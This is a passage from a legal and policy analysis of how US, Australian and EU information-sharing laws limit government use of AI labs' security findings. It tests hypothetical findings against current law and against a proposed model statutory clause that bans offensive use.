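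The Act's privacy guidelines are more detailed, but they protect people rather than companies. The guidelines must limit how long agencies keep indicators that contain personal information, and agencies must destroy personal information they know is unrelated to a permitted use. Recipients of such indicators must also be told that they may use them only for authorized purposes. That rule would apply to the logs in Finding C, which name the employee, but not to Finding A, which names nobody.

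Section 1502(b)(1)(F) requires agencies to notify Americans whose personal information a federal entity has shared in violation of the Act, but no provision requires an agency to tell a company that someone has misused its finding.

### What the inspectors general reported

Each of the seven federal entities that receive indicators has an inspector general, an internal watchdog. Section 1506 of the U.S. Code requires the seven inspectors general to report jointly to Congress every two years. They must review the "appropriateness of subsequent uses" of shared indicators and give the Attorney General's count of how many times the government used them to prosecute a listed offense.

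The latest report, the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), covers 2023 and 2024. It contains no recommendations, and its main results are favorable:

- **Use:** The inspectors judged that the agencies had used and passed on shared information appropriately.
- **Personal information:** Officials at all seven entities said they had not shared unrelated personal information or received any notice of a failure to remove it.
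- **Privacy:** Officials knew of no harm to Americans' privacy or civil liberties.
- **Prosecutions:** The Justice Department does not count them. Senior prosecutors who review computer intrusion cases generally could not recall any in which shared information had served as evidence.

The first joint report, the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2017), also recorded no violations involving personal information. The office again reported no notices and no known harm to privacy for 2017 and 2018.

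The answer on prosecutions is less reassuring than it looks, because a finding can start an investigation without ever becoming evidence at trial, and the senior prosecutors were speaking from memory about one type of case. Congress asked how many cases came from information shared under the Act, but the Justice Department says it cannot attribute a case to that information because investigators draw on many sources. It gave the same explanation in 2017.

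The Defense Department has had the most trouble complying. Its inspector general examined four components, including the NSA and Cyber Command, and concluded in 2018 that none had implemented all of the Act's requirements, according to C4ISRNET's *The Pentagon still has not implemented a 2015 law requiring cyber threat* (2018). Cyber Command had no agency-level policies for sharing indicators. The 2019 joint report flagged only the Defense Department for noncompliance, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Flagged for Problems With Cyber Threat Data Sharing*. These were procedural failures, not evidence of misuse, and by the 2025 report the auditors considered the department's policies sufficient.

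### How much information the audits cover

The volume of shared information has swung widely. These figures for DHS's automated system come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants outside the federal government |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,732,389 | 155 |
| 2018 | 4,407,831 | 219 |
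| 2019 | 4,584,463 | 223 |
| 2020 | 12,041,366 | 252 |
| 2021 | 9,888,099 | 129 |
| 2022 | 809,844 | 117 |
| 2023 | 1,052,596 | 71 |
| 2024 | 10,281,582 | 87 |

The 93 percent fall between 2020 and 2022 happened largely because a key federal agency stopped contributing over unspecified security concerns, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one cybersecurity platform that joined that March. It supplied 83 percent of the collection for federal agencies and 89 percent of the collection open to all participants. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million items. The platform added about 4.4 million items to each collection, so the 2024 total probably counts many of them twice.

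Most of these items are technical details such as hostile internet addresses, and few would interest a prosecutor or a spy. A clean audit of ten million addresses is weak evidence about what would happen to one valuable security flaw. The samples were also tiny. DHS OIG reviewed 17 unclassified items from 2024, or roughly one in 600,000, to check whether CISA had classified and shared items properly.

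### What the audits do not examine

The published reports contain almost nothing about how intelligence agencies use companies' information. In the table that assesses each agency's use, the Defense Department's entry is a single sentence stating that multiple components "used and disseminated" what other federal agencies had shared, without describing any particular use. The law allows a classified annex, so Congress may know more, but a company deciding whether to share information could not read it.

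The auditors' test of appropriate use might miss the uses a lab fears most. The 2025 report treats use as appropriate when an agency applies the information "for the intended purpose of mitigating a threat". An official who broke into a foreign network could describe the operation in those words. The auditors mainly interviewed officials and tested examples "as needed". They do not report tracking any company's submission from arrival to final use.

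The NSA's answers in 2017 show how an agency can narrow an audit by interpreting the Act. The inspectors could not agree on whether the Act applied only to DHS's automated system or to every method of sharing. The other agencies answered for every method, but the NSA answered only for sharing through the automated system and the rest of DHS's portal. It reported one case in which a private entity sent it information by a non-automated process, and said it had not used any indicators that other agencies had shared. Those answers might not have covered Finding A if a lab had sent it directly to the NSA.

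Several agencies also could not tell which indicators came from companies, because DHS normally withholds the sharer's name. In 2017 the Commerce Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said they could not identify which indicators originated outside the government, and Cyber Command could not count them. Such an agency must either apply the use restriction to everything it receives from DHS or risk failing to apply it to the indicators it covers.

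The auditors' independence matters too, since few outsiders can check their work. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. A federal judge ruled that September that eight of the dismissals, including that of the Defense Department's inspector general, were illegal, but declined to reinstate anyone. A future inspector general might hesitate to accuse an intelligence agency of misuse, though the dismissals do not discredit the 2025 report, which career auditors helped write.

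These joint reports do not cover PCII. Their coverage also ends in December 2024, before the Gold Eagle clearinghouse for software flaws and both lapses of the 2015 Act. The next report is due in December 2027, if the reporting duty remains in force.

### The criminal penalty for PCII

The PCII law looks stricter because it includes a criminal penalty. Under 6 U.S.C. § 673(f), a federal employee who knowingly "publishes, divulges, discloses, or makes known" protected information without legal authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must be fired.

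All four verbs describe passing information to someone else. An official who emails Finding B, the lab's wrong access setting, to a journalist commits a crime. A regulator who lawfully received Finding B and uses it to choose which company to inspect breaks the use restriction but commits no crime under Section 673(f).

Some misuse does involve disclosure, as when a PCII official gives Finding A to a military planner for an operation that the PCII law forbids. Section 673(a)(1)(D) restricts disclosure as well as use, so prosecutors could argue that the official made the finding known without authority. They could not make that argument against an analyst who already held the finding lawfully and wrote the attack code alone. Any prosecution would also depend on the Justice Department, which might be reluctant to charge someone for an operation that the government had approved.

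Part 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations also requires the program to tell the submitter in writing if officials determine that someone has lost PCII or disclosed it without authority. No notice is required if it could hamper an investigation or harm national security. The requirement does not expressly cover unauthorized use, and the national security exception would probably cover an intelligence operation.

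Section 674 rules out another remedy by providing that nothing in the PCII law creates "a private right of action", meaning a right to sue to enforce the statute. The 2015 Act has no equivalent sentence, but that would help a company little, because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that courts may not create such a right unless Congress intended one.

### The damages that Congress left out

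In April 2015 the House of Representatives passed two information-sharing bills, the Protecting Cyber Networks Act and the National Cybersecurity Protection Advancement Act. Each would have let injured people sue the federal government when an agency intentionally or willfully broke specified rules on handling shared information. They could have recovered the greater of actual damages or $1,000, plus attorney's fees.

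The Senate's bill, which passed in October, had no such provision. Negotiators then combined the House and Senate bills, left the provision out, and attached the result to a large spending law in December.

A payment of $1,000 would not deter an intelligence agency, but with the right to sue, plaintiffs could have forced officials to answer questions under oath, at least when the facts were not classified. The omission of that right also weakens any argument that Congress implicitly intended companies to have a damages claim.

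### What a company could do in court

The Administrative Procedure Act provides the most general way to sue. It allows people to ask a federal court to set aside unlawful agency action, and companies have used it to challenge plans to release their information. Section 674 should not prevent such a lawsuit, because the right to sue would come from that Act and not from the PCII law.

The lab would normally have to challenge a final agency action, meaning a completed decision with legal consequences. A written policy of using PCII to select companies for inspection would probably qualify, but one analyst's decision to open a file probably would not. A court could order the agency to stop but could not award money for harm already done.

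This route suits misuse that the lab can see. If a regulator fined the lab over Finding B, the lab would see the evidence and could argue that the use restriction barred it. The lab's managers would have a harder time in a criminal trial. Courts usually exclude evidence when the government violates the Constitution, but they rarely do so when it violates a statute unless Congress has provided for exclusion. The 2015 Act does not provide for exclusion, so even if the managers proved that prosecutors had misused Finding B, the jury might still see it.

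**A contract claim** could produce damages if an authorized official had promised to limit the use of a finding. The lab could sue for breach in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large money claims against the government, but it would have to prove its loss. If officials broke a promise by using Finding B to cancel a contract, the lab could point to the lost income. If they used Finding A against a foreign ministry, the lab might have no measurable loss.

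**A constitutional claim** is possible when the information is a trade secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides. The Supreme Court held that if a statute promised confidentiality and limited the agency's use of the data when the company submitted it, breaking those promises could be a taking of property that required compensation. A lab could cite *Monsanto* if an agency gave its security designs to a competitor. The case would help less with Finding A, because a flaw in another company's software may not be the lab's property.

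All of these claims require the lab to know what happened. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they believed the government was probably intercepting their calls with foreign contacts. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they lacked standing (the right to bring a case) because they could only speculate that the government would target those contacts. A lab that merely suspected the NSA of exploiting Finding A would face the same objection, and would find it very hard to trace the flaw's source.

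A lawsuit over misuse might fail even with strong evidence. The **state-secrets privilege**, which the Supreme Court recognized in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), allows the government to withhold evidence whose release would endanger national security. The government invoked it when Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, sued over the NSA's searches of internet cables. Wikimedia had extensive public evidence that the agency had copied its communications. In 2021, a federal appeals court found this evidence sufficient to create a factual dispute over whether Wikimedia had standing to sue, but still ended the case because the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets.

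The privilege can defeat contract claims too. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two companies and the Pentagon blamed each other for the failure of a stealth aircraft project. The Supreme Court held that a court should grant neither side relief when secrecy prevents it from judging a plausible defense. A lab with a signed promise about Finding A could therefore lose its claim because the operation that broke the promise was secret.

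### A stronger promise under pressure: tax records

Tax records have much stronger legal protection than companies' security findings. Congress tightened the rules in 1976, after President Richard Nixon's White House tried to use tax information against political opponents. Under 26 U.S.C. 6103, tax returns and the information in them "shall be confidential" unless a specific exception applies. Other sections of the tax code provide penalties and damages that the two information-sharing laws lack.

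| | The 2015 Act | PCII | Tax records |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prison for unauthorized disclosure** | None under the Act, although the Trade Secrets Act may apply | Up to one year | Up to five years |
| **Prison for looking without authority** | None | None | Up to one year |
| **Damages for the person harmed** | None | None | At least $1,000 for each unauthorized inspection or disclosure, with exceptions such as good-faith mistakes |

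In April 2025 the Treasury Department and DHS nevertheless agreed that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would give tax information to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The acting head of the IRS, Melanie Krause, decided to resign after the agreement. Many immigrants without legal status file tax returns, and the IRS had long encouraged them to file by assuring them that their information was confidential.

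The agencies relied on Section 6103(i)(2), an exception for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. The head of the requesting agency must give the taxpayer's name and address, the tax period, the legal authority for the investigation and the specific reason the information may be relevant. Only officials "personally and directly engaged" in the criminal matter may receive the information. Deportation is normally a civil process, so the exception does not allow ICE to collect addresses for ordinary deportations.

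ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. On August 7, 2025, the IRS sent it about 47,000.

The courts have reached different results on different questions:

- **May 2025:** Judge Dabney Friedrich in Washington refused to block the agreement. She accepted that the statute allows the IRS to share addresses for genuine criminal investigations.
- **November 21, 2025:** Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, of the same court, blocked further transfers under the IRS's policy. She found that the IRS had probably broken the law by accepting requests that did not meet the statute's conditions.
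- **February 5, 2026:** Judge Indira Talwani in Massachusetts barred immigration officials from using the addresses they had already received.
- **February 24, 2026:** A federal appeals court upheld Friedrich's decision.
- **February 26, 2026:** Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had violated Section 6103 about 42,695 times. An IRS official had acknowledged in a court filing earlier that month that the agency had wrongly shared information about thousands of people.

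The rulings can be reconciled because Friedrich and the appeals court considered whether the agreement, as written, was lawful, while Kollar-Kotelly considered what the IRS actually did when ICE's request arrived. The government appealed her November order, so a lab's lawyers should check the later history before relying on it.

This case gives some reason to trust legal restrictions. The statute set precise conditions that the judges could enforce. The lawsuits forced the IRS to reveal how many addresses it had sent and to admit mistakes. The judges also acted against a policy that the administration cared about, and Talwani's order restricted use as well as further disclosure.

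A skeptic can point out that Kollar-Kotelly's order came 15 weeks after the transfer and Talwani's came after six months. During that time ICE held addresses that it should not have received. The threat of prison and damages did not stop the transfer, and officials had a legal interpretation ready to justify it. A court order against using an address also cannot make officials forget it or bring back a family that has already left home out of fear.

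The taxpayers also had advantages that a lab would lack. The agreement became public within days, it affected so many people that some could show a likely injury, and the government did not claim the transfers were a state secret. If officials secretly used Finding A against a foreign ministry, the lab would probably have no agreement to challenge and no court filing that revealed the use. Even if the lab won an order after six months, the officials would already have read the ministry's email.

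## Stronger restrictions and how they could be written for AI lab assessments

Lawmakers could write stricter limits than those in the 2015 Act and the PCII program. They could borrow from rules that Australia, the European Union and American aviation officials have tried, and from the stronger evidence rule that Congress passed for reports of cyber incidents. None of these rules reliably stops intelligence agencies from exploiting a reported flaw, so lawmakers would have to write a new restriction for that.

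### Australia's limited use law

Australian companies that want help after a cyberattack often have to ask the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a spy agency that gives companies free technical assistance but also intercepts foreign communications and hacks foreign targets. The Parliament of Australia's *Intelligence Services and Other Legislation Amendment (Cyber Security) Act 2024* (2024) limits what can be done with the information ASD receives while giving this assistance. It took effect on November 30, 2024.

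The law covers information that an affected company volunteers about an actual or potential incident, including the discovery of a vulnerability. It also covers information that ASD "acquired or prepared" with the company's consent. American law has no clear equivalent. If ASD engineers tested a lab's network with permission and discovered Finding B, the wrong access setting, the limits would cover that finding. The protection is also automatic, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Limited use obligation is now law* (2024), so a company cannot lose it by forgetting to label the information.

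ASD may pass the information to others only for these purposes:

- performing any of ASD's own functions, such as helping the company or advising others
- briefing government ministers
- helping federal and state bodies, including the National Cyber Security Coordinator, respond to incidents
- supporting Australia's other intelligence agencies and the inspector general who oversees them
- supporting the national criminal intelligence commission and federal enforcement bodies

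The law therefore still allows the information to be used for intelligence and in criminal matters. It also restricts only what ASD passes on and what recipients do with it, not how ASD itself uses the information. For example, the law would not stop ASD from using Finding A, the flaw in the virtualization software, to read a foreign ministry's email.

The law protects Finding B much better. Neither ASD nor a recipient may use the information to investigate or punish a civil or regulatory violation by the company that supplied it. Police may use it to investigate the company for a crime, but prosecutors generally may not use it as evidence against the company. The main exceptions are cases about lying to officials or obstructing them in connection with this law. The evidence rule does not expressly exclude other evidence that police find by following up the information.

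The protection also does not cover information about a company once the details identifying the company are removed, so ASD could argue that the law does not cover a report of Finding A that omits the lab's name. The penalty for recipients who misuse information is a modest fine, which does not apply to the government or its officers, although officers may be liable under Australia's Criminal Code.

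### Aviation safety reports

The American system for reporting aviation hazards keeps reports away from the regulator. In December 1974, a TWA flight crashed into a Virginia mountaintop after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain, but only that airline's pilots heard about it. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then agreed to pay for a reporting system and asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run it.

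The system has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976. It now usually receives more than 10,000 a month, though it received 8,846 in February 2026. NASA has used the reports to issue more than 8,150 safety alerts.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the safeguards. NASA removes details that could identify anyone involved, returns the reporter's identification strip as a receipt, and keeps no copy of the strip. The FAA promises not to seek the reports and may not use them, or "information derived therefrom", in an enforcement action. The ban on using derived information goes further than Australia's evidence rule because it covers what an inspector learns by following up a report.

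Reports of crimes and accidents are exceptions. NASA sends crime reports to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accident reports to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, without removing the names.

The FAA can still punish a violation it learns about in another way, but a pilot who reported it may escape the penalty. The FAA waives fines and license suspensions if the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days and had no violation in the previous five years, and if the violation was accidental and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence. This gives pilots a reason to report even when they expect the FAA to find out.

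An AI lab could not rely on anonymity as pilots do. Thousands of pilots might have made a given mistake, but only about five companies run leading labs, and a description of one lab's storage system could identify it. A lab's security findings would also be more useful to a spy than a report of a confusing runway sign. Separating roles would still help if labs' findings went to a body without enforcement or intelligence duties. CAISI does not currently qualify, because the NSA takes part in its testing group.

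### The American incident-reporting law

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 has a stronger evidence rule than the 2015 Act. Under 6 U.S.C. 681e, nobody may use a company's report to CISA in any trial or hearing, or demand it in discovery. The rule also protects drafts, emails and other records that the company created solely to prepare the report, but not records that exist for any other reason. For example, a customer could not obtain the lab's report on Finding C, the employee who apparently copied the weights, but could still demand the original logs.

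Section 681e also bans regulatory use more clearly than the 2015 Act does. It protects a company's "activities", while the 2015 Act covers only "lawful activities", so a regulator could not argue that the ban ends when a company breaks a rule. However, a regulator may use the report if it has expressly allowed companies to satisfy its own reporting rule by reporting to CISA.

Section 681e gives criminal investigators more freedom than the 2015 Act does, since it lets them pursue any offense arising from the reported incident. However, they cannot show the report itself to a jury. A company that ignores CISA's questions until it receives a subpoena loses much of this protection, because CISA may give the company's answers to prosecutors or regulators. The list of permitted uses also includes the same "cybersecurity purpose" and "disrupting" language that could allow some offensive operations.

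The duty to report is not yet in force. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule was still under White House review on November 10, more than a year after Congress's deadline. CISA meanwhile encourages voluntary reports, which the PCII program can protect, and its new form includes a question about whether an incident involved an insider. Finding C fits that form, but Findings A and B are not incidents because they describe weaknesses that nobody is known to have exploited.

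### The European Union's reporting rules

Cybersecurity experts have demanded the restriction that the other models lack. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires companies that make software and connected devices to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting. In October 2023, experts warned in an open letter that an early version of the law would give dozens of government agencies a live database of unpatched flaws. R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023) reproduces the letter. EFF, a digital rights group that joined the letter and counted 56 experts behind it, warned that governments might add the flaws to their "offensive arsenals".

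The letter asked lawmakers to delete the requirement or make three main changes: prohibit agencies from using or sharing the flaws for intelligence, surveillance or offense; require reports only after a patch or other remedy was available; and exempt flaws that good-faith researchers had exploited. A separate letter published by ApTI, a Romanian digital rights group, also asked for a ban on offensive use.

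The final reporting rules contain no such ban. Manufacturers have had to report through a central platform since September 11, 2026, according to *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, a page from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send the first warning within 24 hours, often before a patch exists, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026). The report then goes to national response teams in the countries where the product is sold.

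The experts did win the exemption for good-faith testing. The law also calls for information about unpatched flaws to be shared only with people who need it, and provides that reporting does not by itself increase a company's liability. If someone other than the maker reports a flaw that attackers are exploiting, the national team must promptly tell the maker. That duty is worth copying because it prevents the team from hiding the flaw from the company that can fix it.

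A national team may also delay passing a report to its counterparts. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) lists the grounds, which include a patch expected within 72 hours, details that would let unskilled attackers exploit the flaw, and doubts that another team can keep the report secret. All the grounds concern leaks or premature disclosure, and none expressly lets a team withhold a report because the receiving government's own spies might use the flaw.

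### What a lab can do without anyone's permission

A stronger restriction would give the government only a verdict. An independent assessor could tell CAISI whether a lab meets a particular security standard, or whether it has repaired every serious weakness, and keep the details. Officials could not misuse details they never received, but they also could not check the assessor's work, notice that several labs share a weakness, or help to repair it. An assessor that depends on the lab for business may be too lenient. Prosecutors could still subpoena the assessor's files, and a failing verdict alone could attract a regulator's attention.

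*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement, modeled on bank and nuclear oversight, in which the government sets hazard levels and independent examiners inside the labs verify the safeguards. Such examiners would make a verdict more credible, but if they worked for an agency, the government would also hold the details behind it.

A compromise is to let officials read the full report on the lab's computers without taking a copy. They could check the assessor's conclusions, though they would remember some of what they read.

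**Software flaws could be reported to their makers first.** The Cyber Resilience Act encourages disclosure policies that give makers time to repair a flaw before others receive the details. For Finding A, this would shorten the time an agency had to exploit the flaw. However, CISA could not warn hospitals while the maker worked on a patch, and a slow maker might leave everyone exposed. The maker might also have to inform its own government, as in China, which requires makers to report flaws to the state within two days.

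The lab could meanwhile send CISA a limited warning with the product's name, the severity of the flaw and a way to block attacks. ApTI's letter similarly proposed withholding details that would let someone reconstruct a flaw. However, the experts' letter argued that a skilled person may be able to reconstruct a flaw just from knowing it exists. AI systems make this easier because they can search code quickly, so a limited warning delays the flaw's exposure but does not prevent it.

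### What an agency could accept by contract

**A bar on other uses and onward sharing.** The lab and CISA could agree in writing that CISA will use the assessment only to advise the lab and will show it only to named employees. The lab would have to choose its channel carefully, because a contract cannot cancel the 2015 Act's automatic distribution to seven federal entities. Submitting the assessment as PCII avoids that distribution only if the lab's systems qualify. If the lab shared the assessment outside both laws, the contract would be its main protection.

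Each agency would have to sign the agreement, which could take weeks, and a lab with an urgent flaw may not be able to wait that long. A strict agreement could also prevent CISA from warning another lab with the same weakness, so it should allow warnings that do not identify the source.

An agency could promise to record everyone who opens a finding, delete the finding after a fixed period, and tell the lab about any misuse. Logs would help an investigator find out whether the person who wrote an attack tool had read the lab's report. Deletion limits how long officials could misuse a finding, but it can destroy evidence of misuse, so the agency should keep the log longer than the finding. Federal records law normally requires an agency to get approval from the National Archives before destroying records. If the agency cannot get approval, having officials view the report on the lab's computers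 is a better option. Agencies would probably also want to delay telling the lab about misuse when doing so might expose an operation or investigation.

### What would need an act of Congress

**Excluding evidence derived from a breach.** A statute could require courts to reject evidence derived from a breach, which a contract between CISA and a lab cannot do. Congress could borrow a workable test from criminal law. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that if the government forces a witness to testify under immunity and later prosecutes that witness, it must prove that its evidence came from a source independent of the testimony. Congress could impose the same burden on an agency that had misused a finding.

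The main drawback is that some guilty companies would escape punishment. A lab that expected an investigation might report everything at once, then argue that all the later evidence came from its report. Prosecutors could protect themselves by recording what they knew before they received the report, but proving where each lead came from would take time.

The law could give labs a right to sue for fixed damages, which matter because a lab may have no measurable loss when an agency uses its finding against a foreign ministry. The amount also has to reflect how rarely anyone would discover the misuse. The government's expected cost is the payment multiplied by the chance that a lab discovers and proves the misuse. If that chance is 5 percent, the expected cost is $50 with the $1,000 minimum that the House proposed in 2015, and $500,000 with a payment of $10 million.

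Even a $10 million payment might not deter an agency if the money came from a general Treasury fund, as it normally does when the government loses a lawsuit. The statute should require the agency to pay from its own budget. But officials who fear a lawsuit may then also avoid proper uses of the information, such as quickly warning another company. Limiting the payment to intentional violations would reduce that problem.

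**Removing the expiry date.** Permanent limits would end the uncertainty that returns each time the 2015 Act nears expiry, which the pending renewal bills would only postpone. However, expiry dates give Congress a reason to revisit a law, and a permanent Act might keep outdated definitions for decades. Congress could make the use restriction permanent and let only the liability protection expire. Companies would still have a reason to seek renewal, but the limits on officials would stay in force without it.

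### Proposals for AI companies

Many current proposals for AI companies aim to increase sharing, and some would send findings to more people.

The most direct change for the PCII program would be to recognize AI as critical infrastructure. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that recommends this, with CISA as the lead agency for protecting models and data centers. A lab could then select AI as its sector on the PCII portal and would have a better argument that its systems qualify. The lab would still have to meet the statutory definition unless Congress changed that too.

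Other proposals address lawsuits and penalties. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill to ensure that antitrust law does not deter companies from working together on AI security risks. But antitrust protection does not limit what an agency does with information companies share with it. The Trump administration's AI task force has also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article by the software vendor Emergent. That would address the main risk with Finding B, but a request to agencies is weaker than a statute, and a later administration could withdraw it.

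EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, describes the task force's November 12 discussion about encouraging banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks.

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) calls for an AI threat fusion center, which would combine information from different organizations so that analysts can see patterns no single organization would notice. Its analysts could recognize that the buyer in Finding C had approached employees at other labs. The center would also make it easier for intelligence analysts to see defensive reports, so it would need its own rule on which of those analysts could read about a lab's unpatched flaws.

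States may also exchange information about labs. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests sending confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. If those reports described a lab's security weaknesses, a federal limit would protect the lab only if the limit also applied to states.

### A model clause

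The following clause combines the strongest features of the existing models with a ban on offensive use. It is written as a statute because a contract could not bind courts or agencies that had not signed it.

1. **Coverage.** A finding is a weakness, or evidence of an intrusion or theft, that an agency learns of through a security assessment of an AI developer, whoever discovers it. Information derived from a finding has the same protection until it lawfully becomes public. This section does not cover assessments that a government contract requires.
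2. **Permitted use.** An agency may use a finding only to repair a weakness or protect the systems it endangers, to investigate or prosecute the intrusion or theft that the finding describes, or to prevent an imminent threat to life.
3. **Offensive use.** No agency, and nobody acting for one, may use or keep a finding in order to enter a computer without its owner's consent, except under a warrant for the intrusion or theft that the finding describes. This paragraph overrides paragraph 2 and any law on intelligence or military operations.
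4. **Sharing.** An agency must report a flaw in a product to its maker within two business days. It may give a finding to others only if they accept these rules in writing, but it may issue warnings that users need to protect themselves. This paragraph overrides any duty to distribute the finding automatically.
5. **Records.** An agency must log everyone who opens a finding, delete the finding when the permitted uses end, and keep the log for ten years. Its inspector general must review the log annually. The agency must notify the developer of a violation within 30 days, unless a judge allows a delay of up to 90 days, which the judge may renew.
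6. **Evidence.** No court or agency may admit a finding, or evidence derived from it, for a purpose that this section forbids. The government must prove that any disputed evidence came from an independent source. This paragraph does not limit a defendant's constitutional rights.
7. **Damages.** A developer may sue the United States over an intentional violation and recover its losses or $10 million, whichever is greater, from the agency's budget.
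8. **Consent and duration.** The developer may consent in writing to another use. No agency may require consent as a condition of a contract or permit. This section does not expire.

### Testing the clause on the three findings

The table compares the clause with current law where the lab has not consented to other uses. The PCII column covers a finding that the program has accepted.

| Use | The 2015 Act | PCII | Model clause |
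|---|---|---|---|
| **Finding A:** reading a foreign trade ministry's email | Probably prohibited | Probably prohibited | Prohibited |
| **Finding A:** planting access in a foreign military's network | Uncertain | Probably prohibited | Prohibited |
| **Finding A:** shutting down a ransom gang's server | Probably permitted | Probably permitted | Prohibited |
| **Finding B:** fining the lab | Uncertain if the lab broke a rule | Prohibited in most cases | Prohibited |
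| **Finding B:** rejecting the lab as a military supplier | Probably permitted | Depends on the contract | Prohibited |
| **Finding B:** prosecuting managers who lied about access | Prohibited in most cases | Permitted | Prohibited |
| **Finding C:** prosecuting the employee for theft | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| **Finding C:** prosecuting the employee for an unrelated tax crime | Prohibited in most cases | Permitted | Prohibited |

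**Finding A** could still reach an offensive team in several ways. The NSA could discover the flaw independently. It could also wait for the maker to publish a patch, work out what the patch repaired, and attack organizations that had not installed it. If criminals began exploiting the flaw, the maker might have to report it to European governments, which an American statute does not bind.

An NSA analyst could also remember a technique from the report and look for a similar flaw elsewhere. The clause forbids this because the second flaw would derive from the first, but proving that connection would be very difficult. Congress could require the agency to bar people who read companies' reports from offensive work for a year. That would make the rule easier to enforce, but the NSA would have less flexibility in assigning its best specialists.

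Anyone who obtained Finding B from another source could still use it, including a regulator with an independent reason to demand the lab's access records. Congress could narrow this gap by copying the aviation waiver, so that a lab that reported an accidental mistake within ten days would have to correct it but would not pay a fine. Australia's government deliberately avoided this kind of safe harbor. The Parliament of Australia's committee report *Intelligence Services and Other Legislation Amendment (Cyber Security) Bill 2024* quotes a speech in which the responsible minister told lawmakers that the obligation "is not a safe harbour for industry" and that it left companies' existing duties in place.

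The clause would also require a military buyer who knew that hundreds of a lab's employees could read the weights to ignore that fact when choosing a supplier. The exception for assessments required by contract is meant to solve this problem. The buyer could demand its own assessment and use the results, and the lab would know the terms before it agreed.

**Finding C** would reach the FBI, as the lab probably wants. Agents could pursue the employee and the buyer for the theft, and the NSA could help trace the buyer if it had surveillance authority. The defense might still see evidence of the lab's weak access controls, as it could under current law.

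Recovering the weights would be harder. A warrant from an American judge may not authorize a search of a computer in the buyer's country, and paragraph 3 would stop an intelligence agency from using the logs to break in. The lab could consent, and probably would, because the weights are its most valuable property. Consent is riskier for Finding A, because the lab would be permitting the use of a flaw that endangers the software's other users. A lab that sells to the Pentagon might also feel pressure to agree even if no official formally required it.

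### The case against tight restrictions

The strongest objection to the clause is that it could delay or prevent an urgent operation against the ransom gang. If the gang had locked hospitals out of their files and Finding A offered the only quick way into its server, the government would have to leave the server alone or ask the lab for permission. Patients could be harmed while the lab's lawyers considered the request. Congress could add an exception that let a judge approve an operation to stop an attack already under way. But the government would then need to keep some flaws ready for use, or at least keep a record of them, and officials would have a reason to describe other operations as emergencies.

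Restrictions on sharing can also hamper defense. The European Commission's regulation makes wide access to reports the norm because national teams need them to understand threats and protect their own territory, and it allows delay only when the risks outweigh those benefits. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official quoted by Mascellino, made a similar argument for reporting: "one organization's detection is another's protection."

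Restricting how officials share information with each other can cause harm. Before September 11, 2001, rules limited how the FBI's intelligence investigators shared information with criminal investigators. The 9/11 Commission found that officials misunderstood those rules and applied them too broadly. In late August 2001, an FBI analyst wrongly concluded that criminal agents could not join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who helped hijack a plane about two weeks later. A short list of permitted uses is less likely to cause such confusion than a complicated one, but cautious officials might still withhold a finding that the clause allowed them to share.

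Prosecutors have a narrower objection, which is that under the clause, an agency that learned from Finding B that managers had lied could not act on that knowledge unless someone else reported the lie. Australia's government faced a similar choice and decided to allow criminal investigations. The explanatory memorandum to its bill, quoted in the committee report, presents the law as a balance between reassuring companies and "not impeding an effective and efficient regulatory environment". A lawmaker who found the clause too generous could add an exception for lies to federal agencies, though managers might then hesitate to share an embarrassing assessment.

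These objections assume that the government would receive the finding anyway. If labs would otherwise withhold it, a restriction may cost the government little. Suppose each finding has a defensive value *d*, and freedom to use it offensively adds a value *o*. If labs would share *n*₁ findings under loose rules and *n*₂ under strict ones, the strict rules give the government more when:

*n*₂ × *d* > *n*₁ × (*d* + *o*), or *n*₂/*n*₁ > 1 + *o*/*d*

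If offensive use would add half as much value as defensive use, strict rules are worthwhile once they increase sharing by more than 50 percent. This calculation leaves out the benefit to other users of patching flaws sooner, which favors strict rules, and the harm from unpunished crimes, which favors loose ones.

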